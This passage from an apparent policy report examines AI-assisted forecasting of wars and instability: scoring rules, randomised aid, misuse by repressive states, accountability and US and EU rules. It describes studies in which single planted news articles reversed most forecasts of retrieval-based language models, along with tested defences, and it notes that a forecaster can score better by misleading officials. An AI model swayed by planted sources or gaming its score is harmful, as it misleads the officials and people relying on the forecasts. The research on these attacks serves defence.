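Conditional forecasts also need a different scoring rule. Normally a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by being honest. But suppose a country has a 90 percent risk of war without mediation and a 50 percent risk with it, and officials choose whichever option has the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports these risks honestly, officials mediate, and the expected error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that mediation would raise the risk to 95 percent, officials do nothing, the risk stays at 90 percent, and the expected error is only 0.09. The forecaster therefore scores better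 by misleading officials into the choice that makes war more likely.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules have this kind of flaw in general and propose two repairs. The first ties part of the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that a forecaster who causes a war scores worse. Someone would have to put a value on a war, and forecasters would be rewarded for peace they did nothing to bring about. The second scores only the gap between the forecast and the true risk, leaving out how predictable the outcome was. For a yes-or-no event, an evaluator can estimate the squared gap by taking two comparable cases that got the same forecast and multiplying their errors. Luck averages out over many such pairs. Districts in a flood zone might supply enough pairs, but Sudan has no comparable case to pair it with.

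Neither repair can test a forecast for the option officials did not choose. If they always mediate when the forecast is high, nobody learns whether "30 percent without mediation" was right.

### Logging forecasts and randomising responses

To measure a forecast's effect, an evaluator has to know what the forecast was, who received it and when, and what people did about it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why training data should include the predictions people saw as well as the conditions and outcomes. A model trained without those predictions can fail when the forecasting system is replaced, because the new forecasts change behaviour in new ways. Recording the sources the model read would also help to detect the monitoring and recycling loops.

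If the forecast always follows from the same data, high forecasts go only to countries in bad condition, and evaluators cannot use a log of forecasts alone to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the condition. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify situations in which they can, such as when forecasts come in steps instead of on a continuous scale. An evaluator could then compare districts just below a cutoff with districts just above it, which are nearly alike except for the forecast and the aid tied to it. But few countries are near any cutoff in a given year, and governments keep many of their forecasts and most of their diplomacy secret.

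Assigning aid at random is the clearest way to measure its effect. If a coin toss decides which of two equally threatened districts gets early aid, any consistent difference between aided and unaided districts comes from the aid. If aid cuts the risk of crisis from 30 to 15 percent, a test would need about 120 districts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Withholding aid from one group would also lead to about 18 crises that aid would have prevented.

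Randomly choosing which districts receive help is hard to justify in a crisis, because officials would be withholding help they expect to work from people who may die without it and who never agreed to take part. Medical trials face the same objection and answer it partly with informed consent and rules for stopping once one treatment is clearly better. Officials cannot get informed consent from a city of a million people, and by the time the results are clear enough to stop the test, war may already have started. A leaked list of districts chosen to receive nothing could also cause panic or invite an attack.

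Studying whole countries yields too few cases. Instability begins in about three countries a year, so even if every onset came from a country with a 30 percent risk, there would be only about ten such countries a year. Collecting 240 cases would take 24 years.

Some randomising is easier to defend. When an agency has money for only 40 of 100 equally threatened districts, a lottery is at least as fair as the usual way of choosing, and it does not reduce the total amount of aid. An agency can also randomise between two kinds of help, such as cash and food, or, if the forecast leaves time, vary when help arrives by a week or two. Randomising who sees a forecast is harder to defend. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) point out in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* that whether publication harmed anyone depends on what would have happened without it. Withholding forecasts from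 some districts could answer that question, but residents there would have a strong complaint if the agency knew of a danger and said nothing.

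## How forecasts can be misused or manipulated

The feedback loops in the previous section can occur without bad intentions, but some readers of a forecast will use it against the people it concerns, and others will plant false information to change it.

### Arrests before the protest

Corrado Scognamillo, a UNDP official, told The Economist that predictions of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. If a model gave the capital a 30 percent chance of serious unrest next month, an interior ministry could detain union leaders, shut down the mobile internet, move troops to the main square, and call all of this a precaution. It could then defend the crackdown whatever happened, by claiming that it worked if the month was quiet or that the forecast was right if the arrests started a riot.

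A forecast of instability is usually a poor reason for a crackdown. Most warnings of new instability are false alarms, so a government that cracked down after every one would mostly be jailing people in a country that was going to stay stable. Language models add a danger that older systems lack, because their written explanations can name people. A risk score based on infant mortality and regime type doesn't identify anyone to arrest, but a paragraph on the causes of unrest may list the teachers' union, the date of its march and the preacher who supports it.

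Governments already use AI to watch for protest, and some are trying to predict it. They could also use instability forecasts like those from VIEWS or CAST for this purpose, but that is still a fear, since none of the cases below involves such a forecast.

Much of the evidence concerns China. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who wrote like members of the public security system and asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked it to design a system to collect posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave them general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user's proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of certain people's movements. OpenAI's *Operation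 “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a tool for finding online calls to attend demonstrations abroad about human rights in China and reporting them to the Chinese authorities.

OpenAI banned the accounts but could not confirm that any government body had used these tools. OpenAI can monitor only its own customers, and the code for the protest-finding tool mostly referred to a version of Llama, a model that anyone can download and no company can switch off.

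Two other Chinese projects come closer to forecasting. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports on a proposal from the Fujian Police Academy to use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect "potential mass incidents", the official term for protests, strikes and riots. This would warn the police minutes or hours ahead, as a crowd forms, rather than months ahead. The OECD's *Chinese AI Surveillance System Predicts Potential Dissenters* (2026) says that the company Geedge Networks has built tools that use people's location and internet activity to predict who will criticise the government. An AI system wrote the OECD summary, so it is weak evidence that the police use the tools.

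Outside China, the evidence ranges from routine surveillance to speculation:

- CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, says that Israel has used algorithms to profile Palestinians from their social media in order to "identify attackers before they act". This is prediction, but of individuals.
- Russia is developing a tool to detect and prevent protests using news reports, social media and video, according to Coda Story. A separate AI project for the FSB, Russia's security service, ended without a working system, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*, from the Human Rights Foundation.
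- In Bahrain, Coda Story describes only a fear that the government might turn commercial predictive policing software on protesters.
- Philadelphia's police scan social media for posts against AI data centres, as Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, revealed. That is monitoring, with no forecast involved.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, although many people expect it to make repression cheaper and more precise. The poor record of forecasts on new wars and coups also suggests such weaknesses. But a government looking for a pretext can use an inaccurate forecast as long as it sounds authoritative.

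### Maps of people in danger

A displacement forecast can show where people who cannot defend themselves will be. A forecast of 20,000 new arrivals in one district in May can help a militia decide where to look for recruits and set up roadblocks, just as it can help an aid agency decide where to dig wells. Armed groups can see people who are already on the road, but the forecast gives them weeks of notice.

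The UN migration agency, IOM, published its April forecast for Somalia with less geographic detail than before. The Economist treats this as a sign of the same worry, though it quotes no explanation from IOM. The earlier system, described in IOM's *Somalia Movement Projections Analysis* (2024), projected the number of new arrivals in each district and their likely routes.

Coarser figures protect people but make aid harder to target. Somalia has 90 districts, and a national total doesn't show which of them need tents. IOM could give the district figures only to those who need them, but that group is hard to keep small. IOM designed the 2024 projections to help national and state-level bodies coordinate, and Somalia's government is a party to the war.

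Forecasts meant to help people can also be used against them. The EU-funded ITFLOWS project built the EUMigraTool to predict migration to Europe. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, the aim was to help migrants and make better use of resources at the borders. Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022) drew on internal documents to argue that the tool could be used against refugees. Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium* called for an immediate halt because the authorities could use the forecasts to block border crossings. The project's ethics board made recommendations on the tool's ethical problems in its annual report (ITFLOWS (2023)). The project ended in September 2023. These documents warn of possible misuse but do not report any actual cases.

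Data collected for a forecast can do harm even if nobody publishes the forecast. Pauwels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention*, points out that mediators talk to the parties in a conflict over ordinary messaging apps, which leaves records of who contacted whom. A government or armed group that obtained those records could identify who had been talking to the UN. Aid and crime-prediction programs can also share a supplier. Palantir, which worked with the World Food Programme on delivering aid, had earlier run a crime-prediction system in New Orleans without the city council's consent.

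### Project Camelot

In the 1960s, governments and scholars argued bitterly over Project Camelot, a multi-million-dollar study by the Special Operations Research Office, a centre at American University in Washington that worked for the US Army. Navarro (2011) writes in *Cold war in Latin America* that the project aimed to measure, predict and control internal conflict in poorer countries, and that the Defense Department wanted to apply it in Chile. *Project Camelot and Chile* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints the description of the project that the office sent to scholars in December 1964.

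The conference never took place. News of the military sponsorship caused a scandal in Chile, which led the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to cancel the project in July 1965. Camelot had not yet predicted anything, but Chileans objected to a foreign army even studying how to predict and control revolts in countries like theirs.

The damage from Project Camelot outlasted the project. *A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966) quotes a Chilean sociologist who had always welcomed trained American researchers: "But since Camelot we are very careful." Forecasting needs such people, because much of what a model learns about a country comes originally from local people who are willing to talk. The Political Instability Task Force avoided most of this trouble because it used open data and did not need to send researchers into the countries it scored.

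Governments also control access to local knowledge. The Nigerian scholar Victor Okorie notes in an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022) that researchers usually need official approval to collect data on the risk of genocide, and that the state granting it may be the likely perpetrator. Such a government can withdraw permission or punish people who speak. This can lower its forecast risk without changing the model, because massacres that nobody is allowed to investigate don't enter the data.

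### Planted news

People can also manipulate a forecast by planting false information online. A language model with retrieval uses whatever its search returns, so a fabricated report that the presidential guard is unpaid and restless may appear among its sources alongside real news. A trader who has bet on a coup might want to plant such a report, as might a rival state hoping to scare off investors.

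Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a single fabricated news article to the genuine ones the models read reversed 74 to 82 percent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts only a third as often, so most of the effect came from the false claim. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models flagged the fake but also nearly half of the genuine news, so they could not reliably tell the two apart.

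Those figures apply only when the model sees the fake article. Zhang and Stadie also had three systems search an archive that contained it. Two of the systems are copies of ones near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard. The table covers the questions about politics.

| System | Forecasts reversed when given the article | Runs whose search found the article | Forecasts reversed when the system searched |
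|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one model | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| xAI's Grok system | 77% | 97% | 74% |

Repeated searching is one of the habits that help forecasters win tournaments, but it also exposed the two stronger systems to the fake, which they almost always found.

The figures probably overstate the danger on the open web. Each archive held fewer than 5,000 short passages, so the fabricated article had little competition, whereas a real search engine might rank it far below other results. Some reversals also happened by chance. On stock market questions, the simplest system reversed 33 percent of its forecasts, although its search found the article in only 17 percent of runs.

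In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that a larger archive did not solve the problem. They planted articles among 17.4 million real ones and tested 500 resolved questions. The search still found 84 percent of the planted articles. One article per question moved 56 percent of the eligible forecasts across the 50 percent line, and ten articles moved 89 percent. Here too, some of the movement was noise, because 12 percent of forecasts crossed the line when the researchers reran the system, and 17 to 32 percent did after five balanced articles.

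Lu and Zhang tested small open models that forecast poorly. Always answering 15 percent, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have beaten all of them before any attack. Their study therefore shows that planted articles can reach a model even when mixed into a large archive, and Zhang and Stadie's shows that such articles mislead much better models. Nobody has yet published a test that combines strong models, a live search engine and questions about coups.

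Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or outlets common in the archive, and the articles moved the forecasts by about 21 percentage points whichever label they carried. When the label named an obscure website, a human analyst would have wondered why no other outlet had the story.

The amount of genuine coverage did matter: forecasts moved by 39 points when planted articles made up at least three quarters of what the model read. A false report about Myanmar, where press coverage is thin, competes with far less real news than one about Israel, so forecasts are probably easiest to manipulate for the countries where they are already least accurate.

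#### Why the damage is hard to see

An evaluator may not notice that somebody is manipulating a forecasting system. Zhang and Stadie found that manipulation barely changed average accuracy, because the attacker's guess was sometimes right and made the forecast look better. Coup forecasts already produce many false alarms, so one more caused by manipulation would look normal.

They also planted two articles that argued for opposite outcomes, expecting the models to become unsure. Instead the models gave a confident forecast in a direction the attacker could not control. That could be enough for an attacker who only wanted to make a system useless.

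#### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Disinformation campaigns already target AI systems. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, has published millions of articles so that models will absorb its claims. In a March 2025 audit by the company NewsGuard, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Sadeghi co-wrote the audit and summarises it in *How disinformation reaches AI chatbots* (2026). NewsGuard asked about the planted claims themselves, so the rate for ordinary questions should be much lower. Sadeghi now works for a company whose business is countering disinformation, and a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) raises the possibility that the alarm is partly a moral panic.

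Lawfare attributes part of the problem to subjects with little reliable coverage, where planted stories fill the gap. That fits Lu and Zhang's result. But the audit measured repeated claims, not forecasts, so it can't show how much the Pravda network has changed anyone's estimate of the likelihood of war.

### Fake accounts and possible defences

Many forecasting models also use social media to measure discontent, and coordinated accounts can plant false material there. Jack Rooney, who runs the intelligence firm Aldebaran Threat Consultants, told The Economist that disinformation campaigns are making social media less useful for prediction. Aldebaran sells information from human sources, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible because a model can count fake complaints about bread prices as real discontent.

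Such a campaign can affect a model even if few people respond to it. One user in the Chinese group that OpenAI banned in 2026 called their accounts a "water army", a term for accounts that flood platforms with comments. Hardly anyone responded to most of the group's posts, but a model that counts posts without checking whether anyone reads them would still count all of these posts.

The simplest defence against planted stories is to use only trusted sources. The economist Christopher Rauh told the Cambridge Faculty of Economics that Conflict Forecast generally uses vetted outlets such as the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. This keeps out most planted stories, but those outlets seldom report from villages in Burkina Faso. The software also has to verify where an article came from, since a forger can put any outlet's name on it.

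Zhang and Stadie tested two stronger defences. In one, a second model removes passages that look fabricated. In the other, separate runs read separate parts of the archive and the system reports the median forecast, so one bad article affects only one run. Together, the defences withstood attacks with four articles but not with sixteen. They also changed 29 percent of decisions when nobody was attacking and discarded 39 percent of the genuine news. Splitting the archive requires control over it, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

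Forecasters can run a simple check for reliance on a single article by removing each article in turn and repeating the forecast. If the forecast risk of a coup falls from 30 percent to 8 percent when one story is removed, somebody should confirm that story before anyone acts on the forecast. This check isn't enough on its own, because it would miss a set of planted articles that repeat one another.

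Event data reviewed by people are harder to corrupt, but an error in them can affect more forecasts. IOM's 2024 model took its conflict scenario from CAST, which relies on ACLED's records. A false report of a battle that got past ACLED's reviewers could therefore raise the forecast of violence and, as a result, the forecast of displaced people. The displacement forecast would then seem to confirm the violence forecast.

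### Open or secret forecasts

Publishing a forecast lets outsiders check it. King and Zeng corrected the task force's probabilities, and Bowlsby and colleagues showed that the model had lost accuracy. Both needed the public method and data to do so. Nobody outside RAND can check its new system this way without a published record. Officials who rely on a secret forecast may keep trusting a model years after it stopped working.

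Publishing forecasts also warns people whose own government will not warn them. The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College launched in 2015, publishes its assessments of the risk of mass killing so that civil society groups, as well as governments, can act on them. In the same collection as Okorie's essay, Chiara De Franco observes that officials sometimes leak a warning or issue it publicly after failing to persuade anyone internally.

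Keeping forecasts secret may also deny repressive governments very little. The projects in China draw on travel bookings, police files and cameras, from which the police learn far more than they would from an outsider's estimate that a country has a 7 percent risk of civil war. Opponents of these governments have no such resources and depend on public information. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor uses AI to find traces of protests on Chinese social media. HRF, which helps fund the monitor, says it is the only public database of protests across China.

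The case for secrecy is strongest when a forecast is detailed and recent. A map forecasting next month's displacement could help a militia far more than a yearly score for the country would. A government can also cite a forecast from a respected foreign institute to justify a crackdown, which would be more credible than its interior ministry's own claims. Publishing a forecast may also frighten away investors and aid staff.

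Publishing forecasts daily would also help manipulators. Someone who plants a story about a mutiny and then sees a public forecast rise from 5 to 20 percent knows that the story worked and can plant another. The attacker in Zhang and Stadie's tests never saw the forecasts and so couldn't learn what worked. Hiding forecasts removes that feedback but doesn't prevent attacks, because the attacker in those tests needed to know only the question, and a question like "Will there be a coup in Chad this year?" is easy to guess.

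Forecasters could publish their methods, their past accuracy scores and yearly estimates for whole countries, and restrict district maps to agencies that need them. For forecasts too sensitive to publish at once, they could deposit a sealed copy with an independent body and open it a year later. Outsiders could then score the forecasts, and nobody could quietly drop the ones that proved wrong.

A sealed forecast cannot help the people in danger. If the expected attacker is their own government, it probably knows its plans already and would learn little from a public warning except that others are watching. In that case, the forecaster has good reason to publish the warning immediately, without any map of where people are likely to flee.

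## Who answers for a wrong forecast

A forecast of 70 percent allows for both outcomes, so a quiet year doesn't prove it wrong. But a quiet year is about three times as likely if the true risk was 7 percent (a 93 percent chance of calm) as if it was 70 percent (a 30 percent chance). That is reason to question the forecast, though not proof that it was wrong. Successful prevention can also produce a quiet year. Several organisations contribute to a single forecast, so each can truthfully say that it supplied only a part.

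### One wrong warning, five parties

Suppose a system built on a language model gives a poor, peaceful country a 70 percent chance of civil war within a year. An analyst passes the figure on, a donor government suspends a health programme worth 40 million dollars, and clinics close, but no war comes.

| Party | What a reviewer could ask it to show | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Which reports lay behind any recent rise in violence, and whether its sources had changed | It recorded events and never claimed to forecast |
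| Model developer | Test results on questions about conflict, for the version in use | It sells a general-purpose model and tells users to check the output |
| Integrator (the firm that built the forecasting system around the model) | Earlier forecasts for similar countries, the pages the system read, and the spread of answers across runs | 70 percent is not 100 percent |
| Analyst | What other evidence supported the figure, and how the assessment worded it | The assessment reported the figure faithfully |
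| Official | Why a high risk of war called for less aid instead of more | The forecast left no choice |

The official has the weakest defence because the forecast covered the risk of war, not the merits of closing clinics. A high risk can be a reason to continue aid, since African regions that had relied heavily on USAID saw more conflict after the 2025 cuts. A reviewer can also judge the decision by what the official knew at the time, whatever happened afterwards.

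The integrator has more to explain than the two parties above it in the table. In the Political Instability Task Force's forecasting exercise for 1995–2004, only 11 percent of the country-years in the riskiest tenth led to an onset of instability. An integrator that publishes a probability six times as high for a peaceful country should have unusual evidence, such as an ultimatum from the army.

The data provider and the developer are further from the harm, but they aren't always blameless. ACLED warned its users when it changed its newspaper sources in Chiapas. A provider that made such a change without warning would share the blame for the resulting false trend.

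United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* warns that a forecast can stigmatise a nation, and it proposes similar questions: who created the model, with what data and assumptions, and how its performance is measured over time. These questions don't help much, though, unless someone has a duty to answer them and the people asking have a right to an answer.

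One way to keep that duty clear is to limit what the model produces. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) write in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that assessments made by people have a transparent chain of accountability. They recommend that analysts treat model outputs as data points to compare with one another rather than as finished intelligence. The analyst then answers for the conclusion, roughly as American rules already require.

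### American intelligence standards

Congress ordered standards for intelligence analysis in 2004, after the agencies' faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The result is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. An American analyst who used the 70 percent forecast would have to:

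- express the probability in fixed terms, in this case "likely" or "probable", which cover everything from 55 to 80 percent;
- describe the quality of the sources and methods behind it;
- separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments;
- consider plausible alternatives;
- explain any change from the agency's earlier judgment, so that if the figure had jumped from 12 percent because a company updated its model, the reader should learn that.

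The directive also bans political influence on judgments and requires accuracy, but it defines accuracy as the best judgment the available information allows. It forbids analysts from avoiding difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. This is a sensible standard of conduct, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate a Brier score, so an analyst could make badly calibrated forecasts for ten years and still comply. MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023) calls the objective measurement of forecast accuracy a persistent challenge for the agencies.

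Enforcement is internal. Each agency reviews its own products against the standards. ODNI runs a wider review and reports the findings to Congress. An ombuds office hears complaints about bias or politicisation, but only from analysts.

Compliance has been uneven. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive's 2007 version required analysts to state their confidence without defining levels of confidence, so agencies used the term inconsistently. A former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the probability scale. The same writer notes that analysts often use the scale's terms "likely" and "unlikely". They may do so without the percentages in mind, in which case nobody can check their forecasts later.

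#### Fitting AI into the standards

The directive doesn't mention AI. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, worked out what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. The tool must cite its sources so that the analyst can recreate the finding, and it must separate fact from interpretation. In McMahon's example, a surveillance report that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a street is fact, and "drove evasively" is interpretation. In a coup forecast, the tool would report that the presidential guard has gone unpaid for three months without turning that into "the guard is disloyal". McMahon, a US government analyst, wants ODNI to update the directive to make clear that the human analyst owns the analysis.

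In RAND's 2026 proposal, Stebbins and colleagues argue that precise questions, explicit probabilities and measures of uncertainty fit the existing directives and can be used with scenario planning and "red team" exercises, in which colleagues argue the opponent's side. The precise questions matter most for accountability, because nobody can score a forecast that "instability is likely". Perry World House (2022), a University of Pennsylvania centre, had already recommended using explicit percentages and including forecasts in the tradecraft guidelines. Under both proposals, the forecast is one more input and the analyst still answers for the judgment.

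#### What is left of the 2024 framework

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) was more specific. It barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader. It also classed using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis as "high-impact", which triggered further duties. The 70 percent forecast would probably have counted as high-impact too if it was a principal basis for a decision that put people's safety or rights at significant risk.

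On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind the framework, along with its "associated guidance", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The table shows what has happened to the main rules. The directive in its right-hand column is Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| 2024 framework | Since June 2026 |
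|---|---|
| Warn readers when analysis rests solely on AI | Rescinded. Directive 505 requires notice of AI-produced data, with exceptions for security |
| Assess risks, test realistically and get an independent evaluation before high-impact use | Rescinded. The new memorandum orders testing in general terms |
| Make named people accountable for AI-based decisions | Rescinded. Directive 505 keeps staff responsible for analysis derived from AI |
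| List high-impact uses every year | Rescinded. Directive 505 requires a registry of models |
| Receive and redress complaints, including anonymous ones | Rescinded. Directive 505 requires procedures for reporting misuse |

Directive 505 is therefore important, but its status is uncertain because its risk rules incorporate the rescinded framework and agencies have been told to bring their policies into line with the new memorandum. The directive also exempts free public AI tools from nearly all of its rules when they are used unmodified and on the terms offered to the public. An analyst who asks a free chatbot about Chad could fall outside most of the directive, though Directive 203 would still apply to the resulting assessment.

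Regardless of presidential policy, a federal statute requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep rules on how intelligence agencies document and audit their AI, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*. The memorandum also ordered a successor policy by 3 September, but none appears to have been published by early December.

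Critics and former officials disagree about how much has changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group in Washington, objects that the memorandum replaces a concrete framework with general references to rights. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quotes Mike Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies and sees "a lot more continuity here than change". Both can be right, because military testing may well continue much as before, but the memorandum has no equivalent of the rule that mattered most for forecasts, the required warning to readers. That rule was in force when the CIA produced the report that Semafor described as written without human involvement, and a similar report today might reach its readers unlabelled.

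### European law and UN policy

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by ministries or private contractors. The "prediction hub" in Munich that will serve the German defence ministry therefore probably falls outside the Act. But if an operator also uses a military system for humanitarian work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

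An aid agency covered by the Act has few duties beyond the general ones when it forecasts instability. The strictest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to listed high-risk uses. The list includes systems that assess the risk posed by an individual migrant or decide who qualifies for public benefits, but not forecasts about countries, such as an estimate of the risk of war in Chad. If the agency publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, it must disclose that AI wrote the text, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

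The Act helps the integrator more. Companies that make general-purpose models must supply technical information to firms that build on them, so an integrator has some basis to ask what the model can and can't do. The Act's right to an explanation doesn't help patients at the closed clinics, because it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems and protects people located in the EU. European data protection law doesn't help them either, since a country's risk score contains no personal data.

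The UN system's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2022, call for human oversight, for assigning responsibility for AI-based decisions to people or legal entities, and for telling individuals when AI informs a decision that affects their rights or benefits. On paper, this fits the imagined case better than anything in American or European law. The data guidelines of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, cover sensitive information even when it names nobody, so they suit a map of expected displacement. OCHA's data centre has also developed a peer review process in which outside experts assess a predictive model before an agency relies on it.

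All of this depends on the agencies' willingness to comply. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, but American judges dismissed a suit by victims because the UN has immunity from national courts. Someone harmed by a bad forecast would have a far weaker case, because a forecast harms people only through somebody else's decision.

### Whether people in the country can object

People in the country a forecast covers generally have no formal way to contest it. They can read public forecasts, such as those from VIEWS, and write to the forecasters, but may get no reply. Anyone in the world can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified ones. Foreigners might have been able to use the 2024 framework's complaint procedures, but only if they had learned of the forecast. Both the framework and the memorandum that replaced it state that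 they create no rights enforceable in court.

Under EU law, a credit rating agency must tell a government about a new rating at least one working day before publication, so that the government can point out factual errors. Applying the same rule to instability forecasts would be risky, because the government may be the source of the danger. If a forecast warned of mass killing, a day's notice would give the government time to threaten the forecaster or the forecaster's local sources.

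A safer arrangement would let residents and local groups report factual errors, confidentially if they wish, and require the forecaster to respond. A nurse might point out, for example, that a reported battle was celebratory gunfire at a wedding. The donor could also commit to consulting local partners before it suspends a programme, which would have helped in the imagined case regardless of the forecast.

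### The famine alert for northern Gaza

An ambassador can contest a forecast far more effectively than a nurse can. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is a US-funded service whose analysts assess hunger crises around the world. The dispute described next did not involve a language model, but it shows how pressure on a forecaster can work.

FEWS NET (2024) warned in November 2024 that famine would become the most likely outcome in North Gaza unless food supplies rose dramatically. It issued a stronger alert on 23 December. The alert's central forecast, quoted in Israel Hayom (2024), was that if supplies remained cut off, starvation and disease would most likely push deaths above the famine threshold of 2 per 10,000 people a day between January and March.

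The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the alert "irresponsible" the next day. Knickmeyer (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* that USAID, which funded FEWS NET, confirmed asking it to withdraw the alert. FEWS NET did so. According to Al Jazeera's *Retraction Of US Backed Gaza Famine Report Draws Anger Scrutiny* (2024), a note on the FEWS NET website described the alert as under review and due for release again in January.

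Lew's stated objection was that the data were outdated because many of the 65,000 to 75,000 people thought to remain in the area had fled. FEWS NET had already said that its conclusion held even if only 10,000 remained. Its forecast of 2 to 15 deaths a day matches the famine threshold for populations of 10,000 and 75,000, so the range seems to have allowed for the dispute over population. Fewer people would mean more food for each, which could lower the death rate, but aid groups said that only about a dozen trucks had got through since October.

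USAID describes a more routine review. It says it noted discrepancies in the population estimates and other data in a draft, and asked FEWS NET to explain how they affected the forecast. FEWS NET published without resolving them. According to USAID, this all happened before the ambassador's statement. A funder may reasonably ask for such an explanation, and under Directive 203 analysts would also be expected to explain their uncertainty.

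Still, the request for withdrawal came from a government that was arming one side in the war, and its ambassador had already attacked the alert in public. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, said it looked as if USAID was letting politics interfere. Scott Paul of Oxfam America accused Lew of using political power to undermine an expert agency, though he took no position on the data. Neither could show that the objections to the data were insincere. The most useful evidence would be how USAID treated similar discrepancies in alerts about countries where Washington had less at stake.

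Later events can't show who was right, because the forecast assumed that food would remain cut off, and a ceasefire in January 2025 let in much more aid. Weeks later, the new administration's freeze on foreign aid took FEWS NET offline for several months. A forecaster that depends on one funder can lose an alert because of a complaint, or stop publishing altogether because the funder's policy changes.

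Pressure on an AI forecaster could be much harder to see. FEWS NET's withdrawal left a public trace, including an ambassador's criticism, a notice on a website and a statement from USAID. An official who dislikes a language model's forecast can ask staff to reword the question or change the search settings until the number falls, and each change can look like routine maintenance.

### What five safeguards would catch

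#### Public track records

A public track record lists every forecast with its date, its exact question and the outcome. It can expose overconfidence, and it stops a firm from issuing 50 warnings and later advertising only the five that came true, if the firm registers every warning in advance.

A track record takes a long time to become informative when the events are rare. An evaluator needs about 40 warnings issued at 70 percent to tell whether they come true 70 percent of the time or only half the time. If the forecaster is good, 28 of those 40 warnings will be followed by a new war, which is about as many as begin worldwide in ten years. A track record is therefore a good check on forecasts of escalation, where cases accumulate quickly, but a weak one on forecasts of new wars. It also can't show whether people's reactions to a warning changed the outcome.

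#### Logged versions and inputs

A log records the model version, the exact instructions, the pages the model read and the answer from every run. A reviewer of the imagined case could use it to discover that the 70 percent forecast came from a single planted article, or that ten runs had ranged from 15 to 90 percent. Logs would also show whether someone had repeatedly reworded the question, and they are a first step towards measuring a forecast's effects on events.

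American intelligence agencies already have some rules for documenting their use of AI. Directive 505 requires a model registry and periodic audits, and Federal News Network reported in December 2024 on a new standard for citing open-source and commercial data, including AI services. But a log doesn't help if the forecast came from an error that looks normal, such as a plausible misreading of genuine news. The written reasons in the log may not be what produced the forecast. Once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it again, so a log has to store the answers as well as the settings.

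#### A simple statistical benchmark

An agency can run a simple statistical model alongside the language model and show officials both forecasts. In the imagined case, the official might have seen 70 percent next to 8 percent and asked what explained the gap. This check happens before the decision, whereas track records and reviews come too late to help the clinics.

Comparing a language model's forecast with a statistical model's also shows when the more expensive system adds nothing. In Nemkova's 22-country test, a regression on recent violence matched or beat both language models. But when the two forecasts differ, the comparison doesn't show which is right. The statistical model doesn't use news such as an army ultimatum issued the day before, so an official who always followed its forecast would lose the main advantage of a language model. Agreement between the forecasts is weak evidence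 that they are right when both rely on the same event data, and the comparison won't give warning of a war that neither model can foresee.

#### A named human sign-off

If a named person must approve a forecast before it reaches an official, that person can be questioned afterwards. A country specialist may also catch a mistake that would not show up in a log, such as an argument that assumes a general who died last year is still alive.

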